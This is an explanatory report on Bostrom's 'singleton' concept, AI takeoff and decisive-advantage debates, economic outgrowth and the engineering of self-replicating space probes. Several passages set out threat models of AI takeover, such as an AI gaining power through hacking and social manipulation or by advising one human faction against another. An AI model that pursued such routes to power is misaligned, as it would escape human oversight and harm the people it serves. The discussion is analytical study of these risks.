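# Singletons and space: could one controller spread across the universe with self-replicating probes?

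## What a singleton is

Several writers on the far future have asked whether one power could rule Earth, send out spacecraft that copy themselves, and eventually control most of the galaxies that anything launched from here could ever reach. The answer depends partly on whether rival states would let one of them pull ahead, and partly on physics, since ships need energy and space keeps expanding while they travel. An empire spread over millions of light-years might also break up, leaving nobody in control of the whole, even if a single government had launched every ship.

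Such a power is usually called a singleton, a word that in set theory means a set with exactly one member. In *What is a Singleton?*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2005) defined it as a world order with "a single decision-making agency at the highest level". The agency's powers would include the ability to prevent any threat to its own existence and supremacy, whether internal (such as a coup or secession) or external (such as a rival state). It would also have effective control over the major features of its domain, such as taxation and the allocation of territory.

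Both powers are abilities, so a ruler who could redraw every border but never does still qualifies. The definition also sets no minimum duration, so an order that held both powers for a century and then lost them would have been a singleton for that century. Bostrom treats permanence as a further possibility, which would depend on whether surveillance and other security technologies let a singleton prevent every internal challenge.

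### The forms it could take

A democratic world republic or a world dictatorship could be a singleton, since the definition doesn't depend on who chose the ruler or how well it rules. A superintelligent machine, meaning an artificial intelligence far more capable than any human, could also be one if nothing else could threaten it or thwart its plans. Bostrom adds the "transcending upload", a human mind copied onto a computer and enhanced until it is superintelligent, which then takes over the world.

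His other examples have no ruler. In one, all sufficiently advanced individuals or cultures come to accept fundamentally the same values, and the "agency" consists of those values and everyone who holds them. In another, a moral code that tells its followers to favour one another spreads until it is universal. Once enough people obey the code, and can tell who else does, outsiders do better by joining than by staying out, so they join from self-interest. If the code is also detailed enough to steer the whole world's behaviour towards common goals, the result is a singleton.

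These two examples use the word "agency" very loosely. An entry that Pablo created for the Effective Altruism Forum wiki offers a usable test, which is whether humanity behaves roughly like a coherent agent. The moral code passes only if it is demanding enough. A rule against murder that everybody obeyed would still leave states free to compete over nearly everything else. In the convergence example, if every culture came to believe that one ought to look after one's own, they would in a sense hold the same values, but they would fight over land as before. Convergence produces a singleton only if the cultures want the same *world*, which is a much stronger kind of agreement than accepting the same principle.

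A singleton could contain an enormous variety of agents pursuing unrelated goals, as a liberal democracy does, and those agents could set its policy themselves or elect the people who do. A machine singleton might go unnoticed, acting only as what Bostrom calls "a subtle enforcer of certain background conditions", guaranteeing security and otherwise staying out of daily life. It could also cultivate diversity among its inhabitants if that served its goals. Bostrom warns against picturing a singleton as a giant, rigid and meddlesome bureaucracy, because only some possible singletons would be like that. *Singleton*, a wiki entry on the forum LessWrong by Alex_Altair, Zack_M_Davis and colleagues, points out that a singleton might have no civilisation to govern because it destroyed it on coming to power.

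For Bostrom, a parliament, a tyrant, a hidden machine or a moral code could each be a singleton if it could solve global coordination problems. In such a problem, all parties would be better off if they all held back, but each gains by pressing ahead while the others hold back. Arms races are the standard example. A race to settle space is another, since the competitors might use up much of the cosmic commons (the unowned matter and energy beyond Earth) trying to arrive first.

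*The Future of Human Evolution* (Bostrom, 2004) explains why the words "at the highest level" matter. A state might tax its most ruthlessly productive members to protect gentler ways of living. The policy could work within its borders, but the state would produce less than neighbours without such a policy, and over time they would outgrow it. The selection it had suppressed among its citizens would then resume among states. A singleton has no neighbours, so there is no higher level at which selection could resume. This makes a singleton able to solve such problems, but it could also leave them unsolved or solve them in a horrible way. Whether having one would be good is a separate question.

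### Neighbouring ideas

A singleton is most easily confused with a world government, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *World Government* (2006) describes as all humankind united under one common political authority. Bostrom calls a world government "only one type of singleton among many", but some world governments would not be singletons. Immanuel Kant feared that laws lose their force as a government extends its range, so that a universal despotism would eventually collapse into anarchy. A world government in that condition could not put down internal threats, so it would fail the first half of the definition.

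Kant preferred a federation of free states that would secure each member's freedom without acquiring the powers of a state itself. This federation would not be a singleton, because its members would keep final authority. The political theorist Alexander Wendt has argued that a world state is inevitable. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this state would hold a global monopoly on the legitimate use of force. That is much closer to a singleton, although a singleton would only have to be able to impose its decisions, whether or not it was legitimate.

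A hegemon is the strongest state in a system of states. After the Soviet Union collapsed, the United States had no equal in military or economic power, but it still could not stop North Korea from testing a nuclear weapon in 2006. Political scientists often call such a world unipolar because, by their count, it has only one great power. For this report's question, multipolar is the better term, because several independent powers persist and none can overrule all the rest. A hegemon is therefore closer in power to its nearest rival than to a singleton, even if it spends far more on its military than that rival does.

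A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough for its holder to achieve complete domination if it chooses. Such a lead is a possible means of creating a singleton, which is a kind of world order, but either can exist without the other. *AGI and World Government* (2026), a note from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, describes how the first project to build artificial general intelligence might gain such a lead and become a de facto world government. If the project chose instead to give power back, for instance by publishing its models or handing them to political leaders, no singleton would follow even though the project had held the advantage. A singleton would also form without anyone ever having been ahead if all cultures converged on the same values.

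One disputed historical example is the United States when it alone had atomic bombs. In *Superintelligence 7* (KatjaGrace, 2014), a discussion in an online reading group on Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, a participant named JoshuaFox suggested that the United States may have held a decisive strategic advantage during that period. On this view, it could have struck Soviet cities, built more bombs while the Soviet Union was off balance, and gone on to dominate the world. Another participant, Lumifer, replied that the Soviet Union had recently recovered from losing much of its territory and army and most of its industry, and that losing a few cities would more probably have provoked it into overrunning the rest of Europe. Lumifer's argument seems stronger for the first year or so, when the bombs were few. But if JoshuaFox was right, the United States could have become a singleton and did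 not do so before it lost its advantage.

Writers on military affairs sometimes use the word more loosely. Zweibelson (2023), an official at the US Space Command, raises the prospect of a catastrophic war between those who have a working AI singleton and those trying to develop one. If the outcome of such a war would be in doubt, the first group has a powerful AI but not a singleton in Bostrom's sense.

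### Hard cases

Two nuclear powers that deter each other are not a singleton, even if they keep the peace for decades and seem to form a single order. Each can destroy the other, so neither can prevent threats to its own supremacy, and no agency stands above them both. *The Future of Human Evolution* does list a stable alliance of leading powers as a possible singleton, supposing that advanced agents could commit themselves permanently and prove to one another that they had done so. The allies might have the same weapons and disagreements as the two rivals, but they could no longer leave the alliance.

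One proposal for binding rivals is a treaty that machines enforce and that neither signatory can switch off. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022), in *AGI and Lock-in*, suggest that groups with serious disagreements could jointly design AI systems around a compromise, then give those systems the military means to uphold it. *Freeing Thucydides*, an essay on how AI might end great-power rivalry, explains that a state that disarms alone cannot hold its neighbours to a promise not to take advantage. States therefore stay armed even when all of them would prefer to spend the money on something else. In the essay's account, the machines would provide the enforcer that states lack, one that every side trusts and that can detect and punish cheating. The essay calls this enforcer a singleton, with a monopoly on hard power "though not necessarily other aspects of the future".

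That qualification makes the case hard. The enforcer has the first of the two powers, as long as no strong state remains outside the treaty. It is less clear that it has the second, because a machine whose rules concern only weapons doesn't set taxes. But Bostrom clearly counts his near-invisible enforcer of security as a singleton, and that enforcer may do no more than this one. The most sensible reading is probably that whoever holds all the weapons also controls the allocation of territory, since no border can then be moved by force without the holder's consent. On that reading, the enforcer of a treaty that disarmed everyone and froze the borders would narrowly qualify as a singleton, but the enforcer of a ban on one class of weapon would not, because the signatories' armies could still fight with other weapons. If the signatories could rewrite the rules by joint agreement, the highest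 agency would be the signatories acting together, and the machines would enforce their decisions.

Bostrom says that a government of the whole Earth is not a singleton if there are independent space colonies or alien civilisations within reach. He makes no exception for small colonies, so an independent settlement of a few thousand people on Mars would be enough. But if Earth could overrule the settlement at any time and chose not to, the settlement would be more like a self-governing province, and a singleton can contain any number of those.

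The last case is two empires so far apart that neither can ever affect the other. Each can be a singleton, because Bostrom allows many singletons in one universe if they are out of causal contact. The number of singletons therefore depends partly on the layout of the universe, and an empire whose far regions drifted out of contact would at some point become two. The definition doesn't settle the wide range of cases between the Martian colony and the unreachable empire, where messages arrive but take thousands or millions of years. An expanding singleton would have to operate in that range.

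### From one planet to the reachable universe

Three other concepts connect this political idea to space. A self-replicating probe, also called a von Neumann probe, is a spacecraft that travels to another star or galaxy and builds copies of itself from material it finds there. A Dyson swarm is a very large number of solar collectors that orbit a star and capture much of its light. Finnveden and colleagues use "value lock-in" to mean an event that greatly narrows the set of values that powerful actors might ever hold.

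With these in hand it is possible to state what the strong scenario requires, the one in which a single controller takes most of the reachable universe and keeps it. There are five claims:

1. One power forms. Some agency on Earth or in the solar system becomes a singleton.
2. It can build and launch. Self-replicating probes work, and the power can gather enough energy to send them to other stars and other galaxies.
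3. It keeps rivals out. Nobody else, whether from Earth or from elsewhere, takes a large share of the same territory or takes it back later.
4. It stays one. The settlements go on acting as parts of a single agency despite the distances between them.
5. Its values last. What the controller aims at after a million or a billion years is still recognisably what it aimed at when it launched.

If each claim had an 80 per cent chance of being true given the ones before it, the whole chain would have about a 33 per cent chance. The outcome would also depend on which claim was false. If only the fourth were false, probes from one source would still fill the reachable universe, but many independent successors would own it. If only the fifth were false, there would still be one controller, but it would pursue something its founders never wanted.

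The claims also don't have to come true in the order listed. If a singleton already rules Earth, it can keep out rivals from Earth mostly by stopping anyone from leaving. Finnveden and colleagues think that a dominant institution could watch its subjects closely enough to do that; the main exception they see is alien civilisations. But a state that was only somewhat ahead might win supremacy by expanding into space. A commenter on *3 stages of competition for the long term future*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argued that whoever starts a Dyson swarm first has a high chance of gaining a decisive strategic advantage, if AI has not already decided the contest. On that view, the struggle for space would come first and produce the singleton on Earth.

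## Whether one power would come to rule Earth

The singleton hypothesis is the claim that intelligent life from Earth will eventually form a singleton. In 2005 Bostrom called this an open question but thought it "more likely true than not". His reasons were that political units have grown larger over history, that a breakthrough in AI or nanotechnology could put one group far ahead of the rest, and that people may come to want a single authority as they face problems that need one.

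The word "eventually" makes the hypothesis easier to satisfy than it sounds. If a singleton had a 1 per cent chance of forming in each century, the chance of getting at least one would pass 50 per cent after 69 centuries. But that calculation assumes the opportunity never closes, and it might close early, because a government of Earth isn't a singleton while independent colonies are within reach. The singleton would also have to last. Assadi points out in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* that a world government that broke up after a million years would have ruled for only a tiny fraction of the time Earth can support life. If Earth has a billion years left, that fraction is 0.1 per cent.

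### The trend towards larger states

Bostrom's series runs from bands of hunter-gatherers through chiefdoms, city-states and nation states to multinational organisations and regional alliances. If the series continues far enough, it ends in a single unit. Assadi sees a similar pattern in biology, where single cells came first, then simple bodies such as sponges, then bodies with specialised parts, then animals that live in colonies and packs.

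But no state has ever ruled the whole world, as Assadi also notes, and a trend towards larger units fits a world that settles into two or three blocs just as well as one that unites. The last merger would also differ from most earlier ones, because communities have often united against an outside enemy, as the American colonies did against Britain, and the last two blocs on Earth would have none.

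Assadi considers two ways the last step could happen anyway. States might hand over power more or less voluntarily. The International Atomic Energy Agency helps countries with civilian nuclear power and withholds that help from those it finds to be seeking bombs, but it can't use force against them. If bodies like it could use force, they would amount to a world government. Or a movement that doesn't exist yet might bring it about. Someone in the year 600 wondering whether one state would ever control the Middle East and North Africa would probably have considered Persia and Byzantium, and would have missed the rise of Islam.

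The other way is conquest, which depends as much on the balance between attack and defence as on wealth. North Korea's economy is about a twentieth the size of South Korea's, but its nuclear weapons and the artillery within range of Seoul give it far more than a twentieth of South Korea's influence. If future weapons favour defenders in the same way, poor states could hold out against very rich ones. If only one nuclear power learned to block missiles, it might conquer the world without becoming any richer. Bostrom also expects information technology to have mixed effects, because better surveillance and reliable lie detection would help a central authority while widespread cryptography would make some kinds of central control harder.

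### How long a lead would have to last

Behrens, Alfour and Miotti use "dominance doctrine" to mean the prediction that whoever first builds sufficiently advanced AI will gain overwhelming superiority over everyone else. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom argued that the outcome depends on how the time gap between the leading project and the next compares with the duration of the takeoff, meaning the rise of an AI system from roughly human ability to far beyond it.

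If the takeoff lasts hours, days or weeks, the first project will almost certainly finish before the second begins. If it lasts many years, several projects will probably go through it together, and there may never be one far ahead of the rest. Bostrom compared this with past races between the superpowers. The Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb 49 months after the United States did, and the United States put a person into space one month after the Soviet Union. Gaps of a few months to a few years seem typical, longer than a fast takeoff but shorter than a slow one.

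The faster ability grows, the more a head start matters. Suppose the second project is always six months behind. If ability doubles every 18 months, the leader is 26 per cent more capable. If it doubles every week, the leader is 26 doublings ahead, or about 67 million times as capable.

The takeoff might also speed up. Bostrom describes the rate of improvement as the design effort going into a system divided by the difficulty of improving it further. Once the system does much of the design work itself, each improvement adds to the effort behind the next one. In an example Bostrom offers only as an illustration, outside work has been doubling a system's capacity every 18 months when the system starts to contribute as much as everyone else. Its next doubling takes 7.5 months, and within 18 months it has grown a thousandfold. A rival that followed the same curve six months later would by then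 have grown less than fourfold. Two projects that were nearly level at the start could therefore end up more than 250 times apart in capacity, although real growth would run into physical limits.

All of this assumes that the second project can't copy the first. China kept the secret of silk for more than two thousand years, but no important modern technology has stayed in one country for nearly that long. Bostrom thought an AI project might leak less than a human one, since an AI has no disgruntled employees for a rival to bribe. The AI researcher Paul Christiano, in a guest contribution to Katja Grace's reading group, doubted for a different reason that one project could outcompete the world. He argued that a small group with a new technology usually sells it to the rest of society, and that a group that doesn't sell still does research more slowly than the rest of the world and gets overtaken.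 He estimated that a team with a budget of a billion dollars would need roughly a 10,000-fold jump in productivity to outcompete everyone else. Even that would give it the equivalent of only 10 trillion dollars, a modest fraction of world output.

Another participant, diegocaleiro, replied that a project needn't outproduce the world if it can gain control of something smaller, such as the major armies, or if it is good at stealing. Christiano answered that AI looked better suited to production than to war, so governments would be more likely to confiscate a dominant firm's assets than to lose their own to it. The group's best historical case for a small force taking over was the Spanish conquests of the Aztec and Inca empires, each begun by a few hundred men. Critics in the thread objected that much of the Spanish success was due to epidemics and large numbers of local allies. Daniel Kokotajlo,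 who writes forecasts about AI, thought the allies strengthened the comparison, because an AI could also take power by advising one human faction against another. He seems right about the allies, but the epidemics are harder to answer because they were luck that a plan for world domination couldn't count on.

Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, argued that even a slow takeoff could produce a decisive lead, because a lead of a given number of months covers more progress when everything is moving faster. Kokotajlo later said that the argument contained a big mistake. An obvious weakness is that copying might speed up too, in which case the lead would shrink in months and cover no more progress than before.

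Capability alone wouldn't be enough for one power to rule Earth either. KatjaGrace notes that copies of one AI system could together outperform all of humanity without giving anyone a decisive strategic advantage, because thousands of competing firms and governments might own the copies.

### Would growth happen in one place?

The economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky spent much of late 2008 arguing about whether one project could get far ahead of the rest of the world. Their exchange later became a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). Yudkowsky expected a "fast, local increase in capability" (quoted in *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*). "Fast" meant weeks or hours, and "local" meant that one AI would improve itself until it could quickly make advances that would take humans decades.

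Hanson expected something more like the coming of farming or industry. As *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* retells it, many people would improve many technologies over decades, and each advance would make others possible, as gears led to steam engines and steam engines to railways. He took intelligence to mean being good at a great many mental tasks, each needing its own well-made parts, so no single improvement would raise it as a whole. To outgrow the rest of the world, a project would have to be better at inventing thousands of such parts than everyone else combined. If it sold its inventions, others would build on them, and if it kept them secret, it would lose the income it needed to grow.

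Hanson and Yudkowsky disagree mainly about whether a few insights could improve almost everything at once, including the search for further insights. Hanson had worked in AI research for nine years and had never seen the choice between reasonable overall designs make a huge difference. Yudkowsky's scenario requires at least one such difference, and it must stay within one project.

Events since then partly support each side. Today's leading AI systems are general, trained by broadly similar methods on a huge range of tasks, and don't look much like Hanson's thousands of separately made parts. But the methods spread quickly between companies, and the companies depend on chips, money and electricity from the wider economy, much as Hanson expected. The hardest test of both predictions would come when AI systems do nearly all the work of designing their successors, which hasn't happened yet.

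In late 2026 no AI developer had a lead that looked decisive from outside. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set a record on a combined index of AI benchmarks on November 9. On November 17 the research group Epoch AI reported, in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied it. The best Chinese models that anyone can download were some months behind the American leaders. Public scores could hide a wider gap, because the leading companies also have stronger unreleased models. *On the Baker-Anthropic Conversation, Power Acquisition and Escape Velocity* suggests watching companies' revenue growth and each country's share of the computing power used for AI, which should show over the coming years whether anyone's lead is growing.

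### Outgrowing everyone else without a war

A country that could make its rivals economically irrelevant might not need to defeat them. Tom Davidson examines this possibility in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025). In ordinary exponential growth, two economies that grow at the same rate keep the same relative size. Davidson expects this to change once AI and robots can do mental and physical work. Output could then buy more labour, which would make more output, so the growth rate would rise as the economy got larger. He acknowledges that most economists don't expect AI to speed growth up this much.

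In the simplest version, an economy's growth rate is proportional to its output. If Y is output and k is a constant, then dY/dt = kY², and an economy that starts at Y₀ has output Y₀/(1 − kY₀t) after t years. For example, two economies that don't trade or copy each other might start with outputs of 60 for A and 40 for B. If k is 0.001, A at first grows at 6 per cent a year and B at 4 per cent. The table compares this with a world in which both grow at a steady 5 per cent.

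| Year | A and B, steady 5% | A's share | A and B, rate rises with size | A's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 and 40 | 60% | 60 and 40 | 60% |
| 5 | 77 and 51 | 60% | 86 and 50 | 63% |
| 10 | 98 and 65 | 60% | 150 and 67 | 69% |
| 15 | 125 and 83 | 60% | 600 and 100 | 86% |
| 16 | 131 and 87 | 60% | 1,500 and 111 | 93% |
| 16.6 | 135 and 90 | 60% | 15,000 and 119 | 99% |

For ten years A hardly seems to pull ahead, and nearly all of its gain comes in the last two years. B's output never falls, and it triples overall. The formula sends A's output to infinity shortly after the last row, which is impossible in a real economy, so the argument depends on how far growth can accelerate before it hits a limit. Davidson estimates that output would have to double every couple of years for one country to end up with nearly everything, and he thinks doubling times of weeks may eventually be possible.

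Trade changes the result. If A and B trade so freely that they work as one economy of 100, both start out growing at 10 per cent and A's share stays at 60 per cent. By year five A has an output of 120, compared with 86 without trade. A would have to give up more than a quarter of its output at that date to get a larger share later. A country with less than half of the world's output can't get ahead by refusing to trade. If A starts with 25 and the other 75 trade among themselves, their output shoots up after about 13 years, when A has grown by only half.

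This is why Davidson's condition requires a country, or a group of countries that trade with each other, to start with more than half of world output. It could then threaten to stop trading with the rest of the world, and might get terms that let it pull ahead anyway. Carrying out the threat would be expensive, since no country can make everything it needs (advanced chips, for example, pass through many countries during production). But if the economy was doubling every year, it might accept a few bad months.

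The United States produces about a quarter of world output. Davidson notes that Britain's share of the world economy grew eightfold during the Industrial Revolution and suggests that a similar rise could take the United States to about 70 per cent. Assadi puts Britain's rise at about 1 per cent to about 15 per cent, and imagines a similar acceleration taking a country from 15 per cent to 95 per cent. The 95 per cent seems too high, because on those figures Britain's output relative to the rest of the world's rose about 17-fold, and the same multiple would take a country from 15 per cent to about 75 per cent. Either way, the country would produce more than half of world output. The United States and its allies together already do.

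Davidson takes copying more seriously than trade as an objection. Countries behind the frontier can buy a robot and take it apart instead of making the discoveries themselves. Suppose that B in the example can always do what A did a year earlier, on two-thirds of the scale. A's share at year 16 is then 79 per cent instead of 93, but it reaches 96 per cent by year 16.6, because a year's delay leaves B further behind as growth accelerates. If B instead stays one doubling behind, however quickly the doublings come, A's share levels off at 75 per cent. So the spread of technology prevents domination only if copying gets faster as invention does.

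RAND describes a split between analysts who expect rivals to imitate an early leader in AI and catch up sooner or later, and those who think the leader could entrench itself permanently. One reason to expect rivals to catch up is that AI companies in the leading country would want to sell their services abroad, where most of the world's factories and workers are. Davidson imagines American AI systems teaching workers in Germany to build better robots with German machines, which would leave Germany with robots that can build more. A government that wanted to prevent this would have to stop its own companies from making very profitable sales. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* expected leaks to stop, however, since no human would know the important secrets once AI systems did the research. According to the commenter, even a small nation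 could then outgrow the world if it had a large enough head start and nobody attacked it or cut off its trade. Those conditions are far from certain. Davidson deliberately sets military intervention aside, and rivals who saw the leader's growth accelerating would have strong reason to sabotage its data centres while they still could.

Some members of a bloc that outgrew the rest could also go on to outgrow the others. If 51 of 100 equal partners can outgrow the other 49, 26 of the 51 can later do the same to the remaining 25. Members who foresaw this might refuse to take part. Davidson thinks a shared ideology could hold a bloc together, and that a single country would face less risk because its government could stop part of it from breaking away.

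To rule Earth, a company would first need a monopoly on the best AI, and then more than half of the world's physical capital, which Davidson puts at about 400 trillion dollars. If it started with 1 trillion dollars' worth of machines, it would have to double that stock nine times. If it had nine months before competitors caught up, its machines would have to double every month, but Davidson estimates that they would double about once a year just after AI matches human abilities. Davidson called this scenario unlikely but plausible, and later thought it somewhat more plausible for a company whose AI had already improved far beyond human abilities.

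Even a country that won this race might not stay ahead. Davidson expects that others would catch up once the leader's technology reached its limits, unless the leader had already used its temporary advantage to claim resources in space.

### Pressure to unite, now or later

Bostrom's remaining argument is that people might build a singleton because they wanted one. Arms races and other global dangers could become more obvious over time, and a catastrophe could prompt people to act. The League of Nations and the United Nations both followed world wars, but neither could overrule a great power. After 1945, the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have put nuclear technology under international control. A participant in KatjaGrace's reading group recalled that the Soviet Union refused because it expected other countries to outvote it. This is a good counterexample to Bostrom's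 argument, because even a very obvious danger didn't make the weaker side trust a body that the stronger side would dominate.

Some shared problems don't need a single authority. Assadi describes how fishers in Alanya, Turkey, prevented overfishing in the 1970s. They limited the number of licences, divided the sea into numbered spots, drew lots for them and moved along one spot each day. They monitored and enforced the scheme themselves. States have cooperated in a similar way on chemicals that damage the ozone layer. The Alanya scheme worked partly because anyone could see a boat in the wrong place, and a secret AI project would be much harder to notice. Another member of the reading group said that a country leaving a shared nuclear programme has to build reactors, while one leaving a shared AI programme might need only some stolen thumb drives.

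Assadi thinks technology could ease two of the main obstacles to agreement. States often can't prove how strong they are without making themselves weaker. For example, if the United States showed how its missiles would survive a surprise attack, they might no longer survive one. Some cryptographic methods let a person prove a single fact without revealing anything else, and a version for arms control might help. States also can't bind themselves to keep a promise, though machines that enforce treaties might change that. So although cryptography makes central control harder, it could help states unite voluntarily. Timing is another difficulty. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that agreements to share power after advanced AI arrives are only feasible if people work on them beforehand, when the need is least obvious.

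If several superintelligent powers emerged together, the world could still unite afterwards. A 2020 summary of the relevant chapter of *Superintelligence*, on a reader's blog, gives Bostrom's two routes. One is a second technological transition, large enough to give one power the decisive advantage that none gained from the first. The other is a treaty, which could prevent wars and let everyone settle space at a sensible pace, but would again raise the problem of enforcement. A second transition probably becomes less likely with time, because the powers have fewer discoveries left to make that could give one of them such an advantage. A treaty could still be agreed later, at least while all the parties remain within reach of one another.

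### How capable a singleton would need to be

A power that came to rule Earth might not need to be especially clever to expand far beyond it. *Superintelligence* proposes a "wise-singleton sustainability threshold", the lowest level of ability from which a wise singleton could take over much of the accessible universe. *Superintelligence 8*, the reading group's next instalment, explains that "wise" here means patient and careful about risks to its own survival, and that the singleton is assumed to face no opponents.

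Bostrom thought the threshold was low enough that human intelligence already met it. A species with no enemies and no deadline could spend ten thousand years learning to build a starship if it had to. Some narrower sets of skills might also be enough, since an agency that was very good at technological research could use that skill to acquire the abilities it lacked.

To take power from others, however, an AI would need to be substantially better than the rest of civilisation combined at the abilities Bostrom lists, such as strategy, hacking and social manipulation. The computer scientist Ernest Davis doubted that more intelligence would bring correspondingly more power, since our ancestors' brains grew a great deal before humans appeared without a matching gain in power. His doubt is reasonable for an AI that has to overcome the whole world, but it has less force against the threshold, which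 assumes that nobody is resisting. If Bostrom is right, humanity is already intelligent enough to settle much of the universe but lacks the unity and patience. Even then, intelligence and patience would be enough only if machines that can copy themselves and cross interstellar space are physically possible.

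## How self-replicating probes would work

A self-replicating probe would carry a replicator, a machine that builds working copies of itself from materials it finds. A power that wanted to industrialise another star system could send one such machine and have it make the rest, instead of shipping everything there. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004) describes a working group that considered how to make a million tons of solar cells on the Moon from local materials. An ordinary 100-ton plant would have needed 6,000 years, which works out at about 170 tons a year. If the plant and its copies could each build one new plant a year, and did nothing else for the first ten years, there would be 1,024 plants, which could finish the job in another six years.

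### A description used twice

NASA's *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (1982) lists several arguments that no machine could copy itself. One is that a machine would need a complete description of itself to work from. The description would be part of the machine, so it would have to include a description of the description, then a description of that, and so on for ever.

The mathematician John von Neumann found a way round this. Sayama (2008), in *Construction Theory, Self-Replication, and the Halting Problem*, sets out the parts of his machine. A constructor, A, can build any machine if it has a tape that describes how. A copier, B, can duplicate any tape. A controller, C, runs the other two in the right order. The machine also carries a tape, I(A + B + C), which describes how to build A, B and C but doesn't describe itself. Reproduction takes three steps:

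1. The controller gives the tape to the constructor, which follows it as a set of instructions and builds a new A, B and C.
2. The controller gives the same tape to the copier, which duplicates it mark by mark without acting on it.
3. The controller puts the duplicate tape into the new machine and switches it on.

There are now two machines, each consisting of A + B + C + I(A + B + C). The tape is copied into the new machine, so it doesn't have to contain a description of itself, and this avoids an infinite regress. The tape can be copied without being interpreted, just as someone can photocopy a recipe in a language they can't read.

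Living cells copy themselves in much the same way. Ellery (2022), in *Self-replicating probes are imminent*, compares the constructor to ribosomes (which build proteins from genetic instructions), the copier to the enzymes that duplicate DNA, and the tape to DNA itself. Von Neumann described his machine in a 1951 paper, two years before anyone knew the structure of DNA.

The constructor will build whatever its tape describes, so with a longer tape it could also build solar collectors, telescopes or rockets. This answers another old objection, that machines can only make things simpler than themselves. It also makes a replicator worth sending, since a probe that could only make more probes would be of little use to an expanding power.

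Von Neumann proved that self-reproduction was possible on an imaginary grid, in which each square is in one of 29 states and changes according to the states of its neighbours. *A Self-Reproducing Interstellar Probe* (Freitas, 1980) gives the size of von Neumann's simplest example as a box of 80 by 400 squares with a tape 150,000 squares long. The tape, which holds the machine's description, therefore takes up nearly five times as much room as the machine itself.

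He treated the physical version only informally. In it, a robot floats in a "sea" of spare parts, picks one up, checks whether it is the part specified on the tape, and throws it back if it isn't. This leaves out most of the work, because the parts are already made. NASA's team described an extreme case in which replication is easy because the robot only has to insert a fuse into another, otherwise finished robot. The self-copying robots that engineers had built by 2020 were closer to this case than to a probe, because they assembled prefabricated parts, while a probe at another star would have to start from rock.

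### Closure

Engineers use "closure" to mean the extent to which a replicator can supply its own needs. Freitas and Merkle divide it into matter, energy and information. The machine must be able to make all its own parts from local materials, generate enough power in the right forms, and control every step of the process. Each can fail in more than one way. For example, a factory might make every kind of part it contains, but too few of them or too slowly.

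If the factory can't make one of its own parts, such as a ball bearing, the designer can add a machine that makes it, but that machine often needs other parts that the factory can't make. A lunar factory that could extract all 84 elements in common industrial use might need 100 to 1,000 years to copy itself, because some of them are so rare on the Moon that it would have to process enormous quantities of soil. A practical design therefore has to use fewer elements.

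Early studies of space manufacturing suggested that a plant could get 90 to 96 per cent of what it needed locally, although these plants made particular products and didn't have to copy themselves. Engineers call the remainder "vitamin parts", after the vitamins that animals can't make and must get from food. Computer chips are usually the main example. Making a few ounces of chips takes many tons of equipment, which a replicator would have to carry and copy if it made its own. Finished chips are easy to bring because they weigh almost nothing.

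Freitas and Merkle think the difficulty would disappear for machines that build with individual atoms. They cite a design for a tiny arm with about 50 parts and four million atoms. If it could place a million atoms a second, it would place as many atoms as it contains in about four seconds. But the arm exists only as a design, and nobody yet knows how to build a factory out of such arms.

On the Moon, 96 per cent closure would be a major achievement, because it would cut the cargo needed from Earth by a factor of 25. It might help an interstellar probe very little. A probe could carry a stock of chips, but if it left with enough for 100 copies, copying would stop after 100, however quickly it could make everything else. Unlimited doubling requires complete closure, at least for every part the machine can't work without.

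Freitas and Merkle argue that complete closure must be possible for matter and energy, since the factories of the United States together already make more factories. They count such a system as self-replicating even though people run it. That definition is reasonable, but a probe would have to run itself and be light enough to launch. The American economy sets only a very loose limit on how small and how automatic a closed system can be, which is what a probe's designer needs to know.

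### The main designs

NASA's team imagined landing a "seed" factory on the Moon, with a working assumption that it would weigh 100 tons. The seed would unpack itself and grow outwards in a circle, with machines to dig soil, refine it, make parts and assemble them. It might run by itself or take orders from Earth. The team estimated that the factory could make similar components equal to its own mass in a year, but expected that reaching full closure would take many rounds of redesign.

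Freitas, who co-edited the NASA report, had also designed a self-replicating starship called REPRO. Fully fuelled, it would weigh 10.7 million tons, nearly all of it fusion fuel. On reaching another star, it would go into orbit around a moon of a planet like Jupiter and drop a 443-ton seed onto the surface. The seed would grow into a factory over 500 years, then build one new starship every 500 years, using fuel from the giant planet's atmosphere. Armstrong and Sandberg (2013), in *Eternity in six hours*, round this to a 500-ton replicator with a replication time of 500 years, although the first copy would take 1,000 years.

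Freitas said REPRO was a demonstration of plausibility, not a set of blueprints. He scaled most of the ship up from an earlier British starship study, Project Daedalus. To estimate which elements the seed would contain, he took the annual material consumption of the United States and removed things a starship wouldn't need, such as the carbon black in car tyres. This gives a rough estimate of the materials, but it doesn't show that 443 tons of machinery could reproduce the ship.

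Borgue and Hein (2020), in *Near-Term Self-replicating Probes*, proposed a probe that could partly copy itself with technology that existed or soon would. It would weigh less than 100 kg and have a body about the size of a very large suitcase. A robotic arm would collect metal powder from one kind of asteroid and carbon-rich material from another. A small 3D printer would turn the mixture into structural parts, which the arm would assemble. About 47 kg of each probe would come from the asteroids, and the other 23 kg, including the chips, sensors, wiring and solar cells, would come from Earth.

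Borgue and Hein call this 70 per cent replication. Each copy would save little launch mass, because an ordinary probe needs no printer or mining equipment and would weigh only 25 kg, hardly more than the parts a copy would still need from Earth. They estimate that launching the replicating version would become cheaper after about 17 copies, or seven at 75 per cent replication. They count only launch costs, and the replicating probe would probably cost far more to develop. It also couldn't leave the solar system, because it would run on sunlight, and asteroids contain too little uranium to power it instead.

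*Bootstrapping Space Industry* (2017) describes a route from partial to full closure. In its model, people land as little as 12 tons of equipment on the Moon over about 20 years and operate it remotely at first. The equipment can't yet fully copy itself, but each generation makes a larger share of the next. By the end there are between 156 and 40,000 tons of machinery, depending on how fast the industry grows. This seems the most natural way to develop a replicator, since engineers could find out which parts it can't make while Earth is still close enough to supply them.

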